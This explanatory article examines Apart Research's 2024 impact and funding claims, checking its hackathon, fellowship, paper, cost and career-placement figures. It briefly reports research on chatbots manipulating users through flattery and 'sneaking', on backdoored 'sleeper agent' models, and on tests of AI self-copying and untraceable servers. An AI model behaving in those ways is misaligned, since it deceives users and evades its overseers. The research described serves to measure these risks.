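# Apart Research's 2024 impact review and funding appeal

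## What is Apart Research, and what did it publish about its work in 2024?

Apart Research is a small non-profit that brings people into AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. It runs weekend research hackathons, where teams carry out a small experiment and submit a short report. Selected teams then join a part-time remote fellowship to turn a project into a scientific paper. Esben Kran, an AI safety researcher and entrepreneur, co-founded Apart in 2022. Its headquarters are in Copenhagen, according to Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research*, but it works mostly online. At the end of 2024, Apart published an account of its results and asked donors for money to continue and grow.

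People in AI safety use the term field-building for this kind of work, which involves recruiting and training researchers rather than pursuing one line of research. Its value is hard to measure because it depends on what other people do afterwards, so donors ask about counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme. Suppose a software engineer attends a hackathon and a year later takes a job at a safety organisation. Apart can count that as a placement, meaning a job or research post that a former participant took up. But if the engineer was already applying for such jobs, the hackathon may have changed nothing.

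### How Apart grew

Apart's first months were more scattered than its later programme. The *Apart Research* page on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, collects posts about the organisation. Those from autumn 2022 cover hackathon announcements, a platform for sharing research ideas and the first issues of a weekly newsletter on safety research. The hackathons, which Apart then called Alignment Jams, became the core of its work. Apart later dated the series from November 2022, which seems slightly late because Kran posted the results of a language-model hackathon on 10 October.

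For much of 2023, Apart Research had two full-time-equivalent staff. It said this was why so few funders had backed it, because two people could run and improve the events but had no time to expand the programme or raise money. Another member of the leadership team and two half-time assistants then brought the total to four. In a proposal from around the start of 2024, Apart Research named Kran as director and Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier as co-director, and asked for money to add two more full-time posts.

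By late 2024 the team had doubled again, to eight full-time equivalents, and the two men were co-directors. Hoelscher-Obermaier, who also goes by Jason Schreiber, has a doctorate in physics and had worked at ARC Evals, which became the AI-testing organisation METR. He led the fellowship, called the Apart Lab. Natalia Pérez-Campanero Antolín supervised research teams, and Archana Vaidheeswaran coordinated the hackathons. The rest were a communications specialist, an engineer who helped participants scale up their experiments, two research assistants and one person for funding and operations.

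Apart Research is best known for its weekend hackathons, but in mid-2025 it wrote that most of its working hours went into the programmes that follow them. It listed "Apart just does hackathons" among the common misunderstandings about it.

Apart also disputed the idea that it mainly serves undergraduates. It wanted to reach experienced engineers and scientists who could not move to another city or leave a job to try a new career, which is why everything is remote and part-time. It is less clear how well it reached them. In the same mid-2025 reply, Apart estimated that about 30 to 40 percent of hackathon participants were mid-career, and added that it could double-check the number.

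### From a weekend to a paper

In March 2024, for example, Apart ran a hackathon with METR called Code Red. METR wanted tasks for testing what AI systems can do, written in a common format called the METR Task Standard. The 168 participants produced 230 ideas for tasks, 108 written specifications and 28 working implementations. METR received test material, and Apart could see who could build something in a weekend.

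Ten of the people who had contributed implementations became Apart Lab fellows and started five research projects. Six were moving out of careers in technology and cybersecurity, and four were still students. One team's paper, *Rethinking CyberSecEval*, critiques CyberSecEval, a set of tests that Meta uses to assess the cybersecurity risks of language models. It was accepted at EvalEval, a workshop at the 2024 NeurIPS conference. NeurIPS is among the most important machine learning conferences, but its workshops are smaller side meetings that are usually easier to get into than the main programme. A second Code Red project, *CryptoFormalEval*, went to another NeurIPS workshop. The other three projects were still in progress about six months after the hackathon, when Apart Research described them in its late-2024 funding proposal.

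Participants don't have to qualify for Apart's weekend hackathons with a CV. They are supposed to do their experiment during the weekend, whereas an academic workshop would expect them to arrive with finished work. A jury of established researchers then reviews the submissions, which show roughly what a team can do in three days. Apart uses those reviews to decide which teams to invite afterwards.

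Each team in the fellowship works through four stages over four to six months, and Apart reviews a piece of work at the end of each stage. Teams must attend a weekly meeting. Apart finds them outside advisers and pays for computing. The fellows are lead authors on the resulting work, normally a paper. Conference or workshop reviewers decide whether to accept it, and Apart has no say in their decision, so an accepted paper is stronger evidence of quality than an invitation to the fellowship.

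The Code Red teams went straight from the hackathon to the fellowship. Apart Research added a stage between the two, the Apart Studio, only in late 2024, and later explained that it wanted to make the sequence more efficient. Its count of Studio participants starts in December 2024. Apart had already mentioned an "initial trial phase" for candidates in its proposal from the start of that year, and the Studio looks like a more formal version of it.

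Before it can be admitted, a team that does well at a hackathon now has about two weeks to turn its weekend report into a polished blog post. Apart Research's instructions for teams, *Blogpost Studio Application*, call for "a meaningful improvement" on the original submission, with less jargon, a comparison with the most similar earlier work, better plots, more samples and some analysis of uncertainty. The instructions advise against changing methods, because teams would probably take on more than they could finish. Apart's Studio team reads the post, gives feedback and decides which teams to admit. A team may also publish its post without continuing further.

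Those who continue spend about four weeks writing a research proposal, which can double as a grant application. Apart expects them to work largely on their own. *Welcome to the Apart Lab Studio!*, Apart's guide for new arrivals, describes the support as templates and tutorials, short weekly progress forms, and feedback sessions that teams can book on the chat service Discord. Apart then invites the teams whose proposals suit it best to join the fellowship. If a reliable person's proposal fails, Apart may place them on another team.

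Apart has since published rates for this filter on an undated page about the fellowships, *A Global AI Safety Research Community*. It usually invites the top 5 to 20 percent of hackathon projects to the Studio, and about 40 percent of Studio participants go on to the fellowship. Multiplying the two suggests that roughly 2 to 8 percent of projects reach the fellowship, though the first rate counts projects and the second counts people. The page describes the programme as it ran after 2024, so the rates do not apply to the Code Red teams.

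Apart presents the narrowness as deliberate. In its view, people who leave after a weekend have still gained some research experience, and its staff can concentrate on the strongest projects. But this selection makes success harder to interpret, because teams entering the fellowship have already shown that they can run an experiment and write a decent proposal, and they might have done well elsewhere.

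### The documents of late 2024

Apart publicly described its 2024 work mainly in two fundraising texts, neither of which is a conventional impact report. LessWrong's collection of posts about Apart doesn't include an impact report from those months either. The collection's entries for November 2024 are a paper on testing the hacking abilities of AI systems and a retrospective on a student hackathon at Georgia Tech.

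The longer text is a proposal called "Research and Talent Acceleration" on Manifund, a website where charitable projects post funding proposals and donors pledge and comment in public. Apart wrote it in its own name, probably in the autumn of 2024, since it describes Code Red as an event of "March this year" and as six months past. Apart asked for four months of running costs, from December 2024 to March 2025. The proposal also covers Apart's goals, budget, staff and papers, and includes a comparison with other training programmes and testimonials from participants.

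Apart also listed risks, the first being that its work might do too little net good for AI safety and the second that participants' careers might not change much. To address the second risk, Apart proposed tracking how many participants found jobs after the programme and how their careers developed. For the years it had already been running, it gave individual cases but no placement rate.

The shorter text is an answer that a staff member posted "on behalf of Apart Research" in a thread on the EA Forum. The forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and time do the most good. Tremlett (2024) opened the thread, *How would your project use extra funding?*, on 11 November for the forum's Marginal Funding Week. He asked organisations what they would do with additional donations, and replying could also make them eligible for a donation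 contest the following week. The question was about future spending, so organisations did not have to report on the past year.

Apart Research said it was raising money to run the lab through 2025 and 2026. It also described what a smaller additional donation might fund: a better website with public training materials, conference travel for a second member of each team, outreach to under-represented groups, and extensions of finished projects. One extension would have moved Apart's cybersecurity tests into Inspect so that the UK's AI Security Institute could use them permanently.

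Both texts report 13 peer-reviewed papers and growth from 17 to 35 fellows within 2024, and both contain nearly the same sentence about OpenAI researchers citing Apart's work. They therefore count as a single source for those figures.

Apart also quoted its prices in both texts as direct costs, meaning what it spends on one participant, team or event, without a full share of salaries and overheads. In the thread, Angelina Li told another applicant, the Shrimp Welfare Project, that charities should include overheads when they state their cost-effectiveness. Aaron Boddy, the project's representative, replied that the figures on its website did include them. He said it was fair to show the effect of the next dollar when fundraising, though the true figure was somewhere between the two.

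Individual donors were only part of the audience that mattered. For money that is not tied to a particular project, Apart has said that it depends mostly on three funders:

- The Long-Term Future Fund, or LTFF, supports early-stage researchers outside the major institutions and people who are trying to move into work on existential risks.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives away money that comes largely from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.
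- Open Philanthropy is a much larger grant-maker that draws mainly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. It took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, as Longterm Wiki notes.

### The impact report of 2025

Apart Research's impact report covers its work from its founding to June 2025, not just 2024. Apart referred readers on the EA Forum to the report, titled "Apart Research Impact Report V1.0", during an urgent appeal for money in mid-2025. Judging by the version number, it was probably Apart's first. In a November 2025 post, Apart confirmed the period covered and that it had put the report together that summer.

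The date of each source matters because Apart's totals rose quickly. The late-2024 texts give a total of 13 papers. The figure of 22 papers, which appears in many descriptions of Apart, comes from its mid-2025 appeal, which also gives a total of 42 hackathons. Longterm Wiki gives the same two totals "as of 2026", although Apart had reached 45 hackathons by November 2025. A reader who mistook the later totals for 2024 figures would credit Apart with an extra half-year of work.

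In order of date, the documents are these:

- Around the start of 2024: Apart's earlier Manifund proposal, which covers the hackathons and fellowships of 2022 and 2023.
- Autumn 2024: "Research and Talent Acceleration", Apart's Manifund proposal for December 2024 to March 2025.
- Late 2024: the answer on behalf of Apart in the EA Forum thread that Tremlett opened on 11 November.
- Mid-2025: Apart's Impact Report V1.0, with a new Manifund appeal and a long reply to questions on the EA Forum.
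- November 2025: Apart's EA Forum post on its plans for further funding, with totals up to that month.

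## What results did Apart claim, and do the figures hold up?

In late 2024, Apart Research claimed more than 20 hackathons, over 2,100 participants, over 350 submitted projects and 13 peer-reviewed papers since 2023. Most of these totals are consistent with what it published before and after. The participant figure is the least reliable, because Apart did not define "participant" in its proposals and the number probably includes many people who signed up but never submitted anything. The prices it quoted to donors are also too low to use as estimates of the programme's running costs.

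### Participants and projects

Apart gave these cumulative totals in its appeals to donors:

| Date | Hackathons | Participants | Projects | Participants per project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Around the start of 2024 | 19 | 1,248 | 209 | 6 |
| Autumn 2024 | 20+ | 2,100+ | 350+ | 6 |
| Mid-2025 | 42 | 3,500+ | no total | – |
| November 2025 | 45 | 5,000+ | 485 | 10 |

The autumn 2024 proposal has two participant totals. The second is in Esben Kran's biography, which credits him with hackathons for more than 1,800 participants and 340 projects. Those numbers may be left over from an older draft or cover only the events Kran organised himself. The figure of "20+" hackathons is also vague. Apart had already counted 19 around the start of 2024 and reached 42 by mid-2025, so "20+" was probably out of date.

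Participation grew in 2024, but more slowly than Apart Research had planned. Around the start of the year, Apart aimed to attract 1,000 new participants by the end of June. It had added roughly 850 by the autumn, going from 1,248 to about 2,100.

Apart's descriptions of single events suggest that its total of 2,100 participants includes people who signed up but didn't submit a project. Apart reported that a hackathon with the Cooperative AI Foundation had "over 150 signups and 21 submissions", or about seven signups per project. For a December hackathon on testing AI systems, it counted only people who had submitted something, and reported 11 projects by 34 participants, or about three people per project. The overall ratio of six participants per project is much closer to the signup figure. If a typical team has three members, only about half of the 2,100 participants submitted a project.

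Most of the others may have dropped out before the event began. In *Running the Bogota Hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*, a local organiser counted 33 people on the first day, and 25 of them submitted a report. These figures cover only one site, and people who travel to a venue are probably more committed than people who join online.

Apart also did not explain whether it counted people who joined several hackathons once or several times. Nora Petrova, a fellow quoted in its proposal, had taken part in "a few". The 2,100 figure may therefore count registrations, in which case fewer than 2,100 people took part.

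By November 2025, there were ten participants for every project. The ratio is partly this high because the count of 5,000 participants probably includes more than 1,000 people in a hackathon that was taking place that same weekend and whose reports weren't in yet. Without those 1,000 people, the ratio is still about eight. The number of submitted projects is therefore a better guide to how much work the hackathons produced, and it has grown more slowly than the number of participants.

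The fellowship figures need a similar adjustment. By the proposal's count, the number of fellows doubled from 17 to 35 within 2024, but the number of projects rose only 57 percent, from 7 to 11. The rest of the growth came from larger teams, which averaged 3.2 people, up from 2.4.

Elsewhere in the proposal, Apart credited Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier with guiding more than 70 fellows in 2024. Apart had already counted 24 fellows in an application from late 2023, which would bring the total to at least 94. But in mid-2025 it gave an all-time total of 105, which would leave at most 11 new fellows for the first half of 2025. It's more likely that some people were counted in both earlier figures. Fourteen of the 24 fellows in the 2023 application had not finished their research at the time, and a fellowship of four to six months can easily span two quarters.

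### What Code Red produced

Code Red, the March 2024 hackathon with METR, is the event for which Apart published the most detail. METR wanted to test whether AI systems could act on their own in dangerous ways, for instance by copying themselves to other machines. Apart Research's *Join the AI Evaluation Tasks Bounty Hackathon*, the announcement for the event, offered prizes for three kinds of contribution:

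- An idea was a proposal for something to test, such as whether an AI system can set up a new server so that nobody can track its traffic. A good one earned $20.
- A specification added the exact prompt and a description of what the system would have access to. Apart estimated two to six hours of work, for a prize of $200.
- An implementation was working code in METR's format. The participant had to have a person run through the task and then try it with a simple AI agent. The prize was three times what a professional would earn for doing the task, so a ten-hour task could bring in $4,500.

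The 230 ideas were therefore small pieces of work, and METR could run only the 28 implementations. That is one implementation for every six participants, which seems good for a weekend. Participants could also pick an idea from METR's existing list, so some implementations may not have come from the 230 ideas.

In November 2025, Apart Research described this as creating "hundreds of Tasks for METR", which is true only if ideas and specifications count as tasks.

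Apart did not report how many of the 28 implementations METR adopted, so it is unclear how much use METR got out of them. METR later stopped accepting submissions to its task bounty programme "indefinitely". *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, a paper presenting a set of hacking tests for AI, remarked that METR's task format now seemed "practically discontinued". METR may still have used the tasks in the meantime, but probably not for long.

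Ten people, 6 percent of the participants, went on to the fellowship. One of their two workshop papers, *CryptoFormalEval* (Curaba, D'Ambrosi and colleagues, 2024), tested whether language models can find security holes in cryptographic protocols, the rules that computers follow to communicate securely. Curaba's team wrote new, flawed protocols, checked them by hand, and built a way to automatically confirm any attack a model found. Because the protocols were new, the models could not simply recall a known answer.

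Apart says the other paper's team delivered its critique, *Rethinking CyberSecEval*, directly to Meta's staff at a conference. Two workshop papers from five projects is a reasonable result for people who had mostly been working or studying elsewhere. But the other three projects were still unfinished after six months, the longest the fellowship was meant to last.

### What the papers found

Apart reported 13 papers, but its counts of six main-conference papers and nine workshop acceptances add up to 15. Some papers were probably accepted at both, since researchers often present an early version at a workshop and later get the full paper into a conference. Two such papers would account for the difference.

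Apart had been less careful with its paper counts before. In its proposal from around the start of 2024, it wrote in one place that fellows had published six papers in 2023, and in another that three had been accepted and five were under review. It also called the three accepted papers "conference papers", although some were accepted at workshops.

The later total of 22 papers seems out of date and too low. Apart gave it in mid-2025 and again in November, even though it had listed one new main-conference paper and at least four workshop papers in between. Apart still gives 22 on its Meetup page, next to updated totals of 55 events and more than 6,000 participants.

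The papers' content matters more than their exact number. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) explains how a very small language model adds two numbers. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper for 2024. Philip Quirke was a fellow who had come from the IT industry, and Fazl Barez was Apart's research director at the time.

The difficulty for such a model is that it writes its answer from left to right, whereas people add from right to left and carry as they go. Quirke and Barez found that the model handles each digit of the answer separately. For a digit in the middle, it does three things:

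1. One part of the model adds the two digits in that column and ignores any carry.
2. A second part checks the next column to the right, to see whether it produces a carry or adds up to exactly nine. A nine matters because it passes on a carry from further right.
3. A third part checks whether the column after that produces a carry.

A final layer combines the three results. The model never uses digits more than two columns to the right, so Quirke and Barez predicted that it would fail when a carry has to travel further. The model did fail on such sums. It could reliably add 45 and 55, but not 445 and 555.

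They also disabled the parts one at a time. On questions that needed no carrying, disabling the part that does the basic addition raised the model's error measure from 0.05 to 3.7, while disabling either of the others raised it only to 0.08. This is convincing evidence for most of the explanation, although they did not test their account of the final layer. The main limitation is that the model has a single layer and can only do addition. A follow-up, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), added subtraction.

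In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tested whether deleting the neurons that represent something can make a model forget it. They trained three fairly small language models to recognise names in text, ranked the neurons by how strongly they responded to place names, deleted the top half, and trained the models again.

One model, DistilBERT, fell from a score of 0.94 out of 1 to 0.03 after the deletion, then recovered to 0.92 after two more passes through the training data. The concept had moved to earlier layers, often into neurons that had previously represented something similar. If this also holds for large models, deleting dangerous knowledge would give little protection against someone who can retrain the model.

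Half of all neurons is a lot to delete for one concept. In another of the models, DistilGPT2, deleting the same number at random did more damage than deleting the neurons for place names, which makes it doubtful that the ranking had isolated the concept. The paper still won a best-paper award at TAIS, a 2024 AI safety conference.

Apart listed a paper by Lo and colleagues as an ACL 2024 paper, referring to a major conference on language technology. The paper appeared in "Findings of the ACL", a companion volume for papers that pass review but don't get a place in the main programme. Apart named six conference papers in its proposal, presumably the same six it counted as main-conference papers, so a strict count would exclude at least one of them.

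### DarkBench and the "top 1.8%"

Apart's best-known result came after the 2024 documents. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots for "dark patterns", meaning design tricks that push users towards something they did not intend. Its 660 prompts cover six categories, including flattery, favouring the developer's own products, and "sneaking", where a chatbot changes the meaning of a text it is supposed to summarise or rephrase. Fourteen models answered the prompts, and three of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, judged all the answers.

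On average, the judges found a dark pattern in 48 percent of conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate at 30 percent, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B had the highest at 61 percent. Sneaking was the most common pattern at 79 percent and flattery the least common at 13 percent.

These rates don't describe ordinary use, because Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke the behaviour. The comparison between models is more informative, though the judges were not entirely neutral; Gemini, for example, reported less brand bias in Google's models than the other two judges did. The paper also goes too far in claiming that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products, since a model's answers can't show what its developers intended.

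The paper grew out of Apart's hackathons, and the Long-Term Future Fund helped pay for it. It is good evidence that Apart can produce research, but its first author was Apart's co-founder, so it is weaker evidence that Apart can turn newcomers into researchers.

ICLR chose DarkBench for an oral presentation in 2025, and Apart has repeatedly described this as the "top 1.8% of accepted papers". According to ICLR's *2025 Fact Sheet* (2025), the conference received 11,603 submissions, accepted 3,704 and had 213 oral presentations. Oral presentations therefore made up 1.8 percent of submitted papers and 5.8 percent of accepted ones. Apart's description would be correct with "submitted" in place of "accepted", and the result would still be impressive. In mid-2025 Apart claimed two papers chosen for oral presentations, but in November it mentioned only one.

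Apart also mentioned "Sleeper Agents", a 2024 Anthropic paper about language models with hidden bad behaviour that survives safety training. Apart said only that its "team members contributed", without naming them or describing what they did, and it left the paper off its list of fellowship publications. The paper may reflect well on Apart's staff, but donors can't treat it as a result of the hackathons or the fellowship.

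### What a paper, a fellow and a participant cost

Apart's prices rose a good deal between late 2024 and mid-2025. Some of the figures below are a total price divided by the number of items. In mid-2025, for example, Apart offered four papers for $100,000, three hackathons for $50,000, and places for three participants for $200.

| | Late 2024 | Mid-2025 | November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
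| One paper | $7,266 | $25,000 | no price |
| One fellow | $3,303 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| One Studio place | – | no price | $1,000 |
| One hackathon | $2,000–12,000 | about $16,700 | $12,500 |
| One participant | from $30 | about $67 | about $42 or less |

The cost per paper more than tripled, while the cost per fellow rose by only half. The late-2024 figures of $7,266 per paper and $3,303 per fellow don't fit together well. They imply 2.2 fellows per paper, but the average team at the time had 3.2 members. A team of that size would cost about $10,500, even if every team published. Apart wrote that it had adjusted the cost per paper for the chance that a team fails, which should have raised it further.

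The mid-2025 prices are more realistic because a paper costs as much as five fellows, which is close to Apart's record up to then of 4.8 fellows per paper (105 fellows and 22 papers). At that ratio, the 2024 price per fellow gives about $15,800 per paper. So roughly half of the increase in the price per paper comes from a more realistic number of fellows per paper, and half from a higher price per fellow.

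The higher cost per fellow probably includes a larger share of salaries. In late 2024, Apart budgeted $284,000 for four months of staff costs with eight full-time posts, or about $8,900 per post per month. The $7,266 per paper was supposed to cover computing, conference participation and staff support. Apart estimated that sending one person to a conference cost about $2,000. The remaining $5,300 or so would pay for less than three weeks of one employee's time, before any computing. That might cover a team's meetings and reviews, but not much of the recruitment, management and fundraising the fellowship depends on.

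Even the mid-2025 prices don't account for the full budget. Apart planned 10 to 15 papers over the following year, which would cost $250,000 to $375,000 at $25,000 each. A hackathon every month would add $200,000. Together these make up 47 to 60 percent of the $954,800 Apart wanted for the year. Some of the rest would have gone to the Studio, and much of it to general costs. Dividing the entire budget by the number of papers gives $64,000 to $95,000 each, but that is too harsh because the hackathons and training also have value.

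The cost per hackathon participant depends largely on attendance. The $30 figure in the 2024 proposal was a best case. It matches the cost of the cheapest event, $2,000, divided by 66, the average attendance up to the start of 2024. With the same attendance, the most expensive event would cost about $180 per person.

The mid-2025 prices assume 250 people per event, but the average up to then was 83. At 83 people, the cost would be $200 per person. The November price assumes more than 300. Apart argued that it could take two to three times as many participants at little extra cost. This is plausible for an online event, although more submissions mean more work for the judges. If only half the participants submit a project, the cost per person who finishes is about twice as high in each case.

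All these prices also leave out what other organisations contribute. Sponsors had paid between $1,000 and $20,000 towards individual projects, and by mid-2025 the cloud company Lambda Labs was giving every team $5,000 of computing. At Code Red, a single $4,500 prize would have cost more than Apart's cheapest hackathon. This support is a reason to give, because each donated dollar supports more work. But it also means that the programme costs more in total than Apart itself spends, and that the price to donors would rise if the sponsors left.

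## Would the participants have entered AI safety without Apart?

Some participants probably would not have, but nobody has measured how many. Apart's evidence on careers consists of success stories, a count of placements, and surveys in which participants judged its influence on them. The best individual cases are fairly convincing, but the totals are much weaker evidence because people who give up a weekend for AI safety research, and sometimes months of evenings afterward, tend to be interested in the field already.

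### The people Apart named

In late 2024, Apart Research quoted four people whose careers it had helped. One was Philip Quirke, the former IT professional who co-wrote the paper on addition. He had become a project manager at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. He wrote that if he got a job in the field, it would be "because of Apart Lab's help".

Quirke wrote that before he had the job. Around the start of 2024, Apart Research published a longer, anonymous version of the quote from a fellow who was still "trying to transition" into AI safety. So Quirke was making a prediction, and he already wanted to change careers. The prediction came true. FAR.AI's profile *Philip Quirke* confirms the job and lists Martian, an AI company, as his later employer.

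The other three gave Apart different amounts of credit:

- Chandler Smith, a hackathon participant, had left an engineering job and was now a research engineer at the Cooperative AI Foundation. He put this down to Apart's "initial spark".
- Joseph Miller first learned about mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers, at Apart's hackathons. He wrote that they "substantially accelerated / partly caused" his full-time work on it. By then he was also a scholar at MATS, a competitive fellowship that pairs new researchers with established mentors.
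- Nora Petrova, an AI researcher at Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, said the hackathons had led her to apply to LASR Labs, a research programme in London. Her published paper came out of LASR.

Six of the ten Code Red fellows were changing careers, but Apart did not say whether any of them had found a job in AI safety.

Apart Research says that Sami Jawhar, a participant in the Code Red hackathon, joined METR's technical staff "largely because of our event". In mid-2025 it described him as a serial entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics. His is the strongest case for Apart's influence, because it is clear how the hackathon could have led to the job. METR co-hosted the event, needed people who could build tests for AI systems, and got to see what he could do. Still, this is Apart's account, not METR's, and METR might have found someone with his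 skills another way.

By November 2025, Apart Research had more stories of this kind. Luke Marks, a research fellow at Anthropic, estimated that the fellowship had advanced his career by 1.5 to 2 years. Cameron Tice had founded Geodesic Research, which studies the written reasoning of AI models, and Zainab Ali Majid had moved from digital forensics to founding Asymmetric Security. Apart called its full collection the "best case studies", so it doesn't show what usually happens to participants.

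### The placement count

Around the start of 2024, Apart could report only two fellows "on track" for research positions at Oxford. It counted 26 placements at more than 20 organisations in mid-2025 and 30 by November.

Not all of these are clearly AI safety jobs. The employers Apart listed in mid-2025 include METR, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but also AI for Animals, which focuses mainly on animal welfare. Apart listed places on other training programmes separately, and it is unclear whether the 26 include any of them. Quirke's two jobs might also count as two placements.

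There is no good denominator for a placement rate either. Dividing 26 placements by Apart's 105 fellows gives 25 percent, while dividing by its 3,500 hackathon participants gives 0.7 percent. The 25 percent figure is too high if some placements went to people who only attended a hackathon, as Smith's description suggests. The 3,500 participants include people who signed up but never took part, and others who weren't looking for a job.

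The count may also be too low. Apart admitted that it had collected little data on people at local hackathon sites. Organisers in Paris, at Georgia Tech and elsewhere had told it about several career changes, but it left these out of the count.

### What the surveys measured

In late 2024, Apart reported that its hackathons had a net promoter score of 64 and an average rating of 8.9 out of 10 in surveys, and that participants rated the hackathons' effect on their decision to pursue an AI safety career at 5.7 out of 10.

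A net promoter score comes from asking people how likely they are, from 0 to 10, to recommend something:

net promoter score = percentage answering 9 or 10 − percentage answering 0 to 6

For example, if 70 percent answer 9 or 10, 24 percent answer 7 or 8, and 6 percent answer 6 or lower, the score is 64. The average answer in such a group could easily be 8.9, so Apart's first two figures are probably two summaries of the same answers. (Around the start of 2024, Apart had called an average of 8.6 out of 10 a "net promoter score", which is a mistake, since the score runs from −100 to 100.)

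These are good ratings, but they only show that people enjoyed the event. Someone who was already applying for AI safety jobs could give it a 10. The 5.7 is more relevant and much lower. Apart did not explain the scale. If 0 meant no influence, 5.7 is a moderate effect, but if 5 meant no change, the effect is close to zero.

An earlier survey asked about career plans more directly. Around the start of 2024, Apart reported that participants' estimates of their own chances of working on AI safety had risen by 9.15 percentage points, for example from 40 percent to about 49 percent. The lack of a comparison group matters less here than elsewhere, because not much else is likely to change a person's plans within a weekend. The bigger problem is that people may feel differently a month later.

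Taken literally, a 9.15-percentage-point increase across the 1,248 participants up to then would mean about 114 more people working in AI safety. A year and a half later, with almost three times as many participants, Apart counted 26 placements. Some careers take longer than that to change, and Apart missed some cases, but the gap is too large for me to treat the increase as a forecast.

Apart also reported that 80 percent of participants found the hackathon at least two to ten times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time. The comparison is with an ordinary weekend, not with another way into the field.

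Apart did not report the number of respondents or the response rate for any of these figures. MATS, by contrast, reported 72 responses to its 2024 alumni survey, a response rate of 46 percent. In a later analysis of 123 alumni, MATS (2026) treated their answers as an upper bound on its impact, because successful alumni are more likely to reply. Apart's surveys may overstate its impact for the same reason.

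Apart Research made its boldest claim in the EA Forum answer of late 2024, where it said its hackathons had "moved thousands closer to AI safety". Apart had about 2,100 participants at the time, so the claim is true only if nearly all of them moved closer, including those who never submitted anything.

### What participants and other commenters said

The late-2024 proposal received one comment on Manifund, from a user called Adam, who asked why AI safety matters so much when the dangerous machine does not exist yet. The question is not about whether Apart's programmes work. Most public opinions of Apart date from its urgent appeal in mid-2025.

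When Apart Research (2025) made that appeal on Manifund, thirteen people left comments, all of them favourable. Eight also pledged money, between $10 and $60 each. Most were past participants describing how they had started:

- Evelyn Ciara had joined a security hackathon with a friend, and credited it with getting a foot in the door.
- Lucie Philippon's first publications were hackathon reports.
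- Jeremias Ferrao published a first workshop paper through the fellowship.
- Eitan Sprejer pointed out that a weekend project gives beginners something to show when they apply for research internships.
- Abby Lupi, an early-career researcher without a graduate degree, had previously thought that contributing to research was "out of reach".

None of the thirteen wrote that they would have stayed out of AI safety without Apart, though Lupi came closest. They were also trying to save an organisation they liked, and people who got nothing out of a hackathon had little reason to write.

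Charbel-Raphael Segerie, who runs the French AI safety organisation CeSIA, commented that Apart had helped him try out ideas quickly. This is a benefit to someone already in the field, and CeSIA had sponsored Apart. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, also supported the appeal, but in its reply to him Apart explained a change in Kran's role and did not discuss careers.

The donor who opened the EA Forum discussion of Apart's finances had taken part in a hackathon and later given about $300. They called the hackathons an important entry point and argued that a donation from someone a project has helped is strong evidence that the project works. Such a donation is better evidence than praise alone, but people can be grateful for help with something they would have managed anyway.

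Another forum commenter, who disclosed a close friendship with Apart's founder, praised the hackathons for ignoring age, school and CV, and said this brought in good projects from countries the field usually overlooks. If that is right, it is a decent argument for counterfactual impact, because programmes that select by credentials would have missed some of these people. The commenter did not know whether the cost per participant justified funding Apart.

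This was probably the "Mathias" whom Kran mentioned in his long reply when he wrote that Apart judges people by the quality of their work. In the same passage, Kran rejected the idea that Apart is "an undergraduate talent pipeline". Mathias had praised Apart and had not called it that. The closest comment in the discussion was someone else's guess that a major funder wanted to move money away from early-career programmes.

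Kran answered that most participants are graduate students or older, but he estimated that only 30 to 40 percent are mid-career. Several of Apart's supporters on Manifund valued it for helping beginners. Felix Michalak, for example, wrote that almost nobody else offers undergraduates a way in. Apart's impact depends partly on the mix of students and mid-career professionals, because an engineer who cannot quit a job or move to another city has fewer other ways into the field than a student who can apply to several fellowships a year.

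### How much of this was Apart's doing?

A reviewer asked Apart Research this question around the start of 2024. If a participant later gets a research post at Oxford, how can a donor know the participant would not have got something similar anyway?

Apart argued that a peer-reviewed paper, especially a first-author one, is close to a necessity for most research careers, and that its fellows would have been less likely to publish without its help. Fellows had reported spending most of their job interviews talking about their Apart project. Apart conceded that evidence for the second claim was "harder to come by", and relied on what the fellows themselves believed.

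Both steps are plausible, particularly for people without academic contacts. But a paper can also help one applicant beat another for a post that someone was going to fill anyway. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Laura Thomas-Walters (2026) argues that a placement makes the field grow only if the person would not otherwise have got there and the employer would not have found someone equally good. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist from outside the field, audited 17 programmes, including Apart, and found that none had published a comparison with people who did not take part.

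Tice and Majid meet the second condition better than most of the others because they founded organisations rather than taking jobs that other applicants could have had. Competition for ordinary junior research posts is strong. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research programmes in 2026.

Several programmes can also claim the same person. MATS could reasonably count Miller as a success, and LASR could count Petrova. Apart lists former participants who moved on to MATS, LASR, AI Safety Camp and at least four other programmes. If each programme takes full credit, the field's total will be larger than the number of people who joined it. Apart can also get too little credit, because a first hackathon is easily left out of someone's career history. Chris Clay, who collected the LinkedIn profiles of more than 600 fellowship alumni for *Where do AI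 Safety Fellows go?*, noted that people are much less likely to post about the less competitive programmes.

Marks estimated how much time he had gained, but did not say that he would have stayed out of AI safety without Apart. Ryan Kidd of MATS defended his own programme on similar grounds, replying to Thomas-Walters that its main aim is to get talented people into AI safety sooner. This is a fair defence if the next few years matter most, but it means that an early arrival should count as a year or two of extra work, not a whole career.

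If, for example, 10 percent of the 26 placements of mid-2025 would not have happened without Apart, it is responsible for about three of them. At 30 percent it is responsible for about eight, and it can claim all 26 only if none of these people would have entered AI safety without it. If, in the 30 percent case, the other 18 people each started a year earlier because of Apart, the field would gain 18 years of work, about as much as from two extra people who each stay for nine years.

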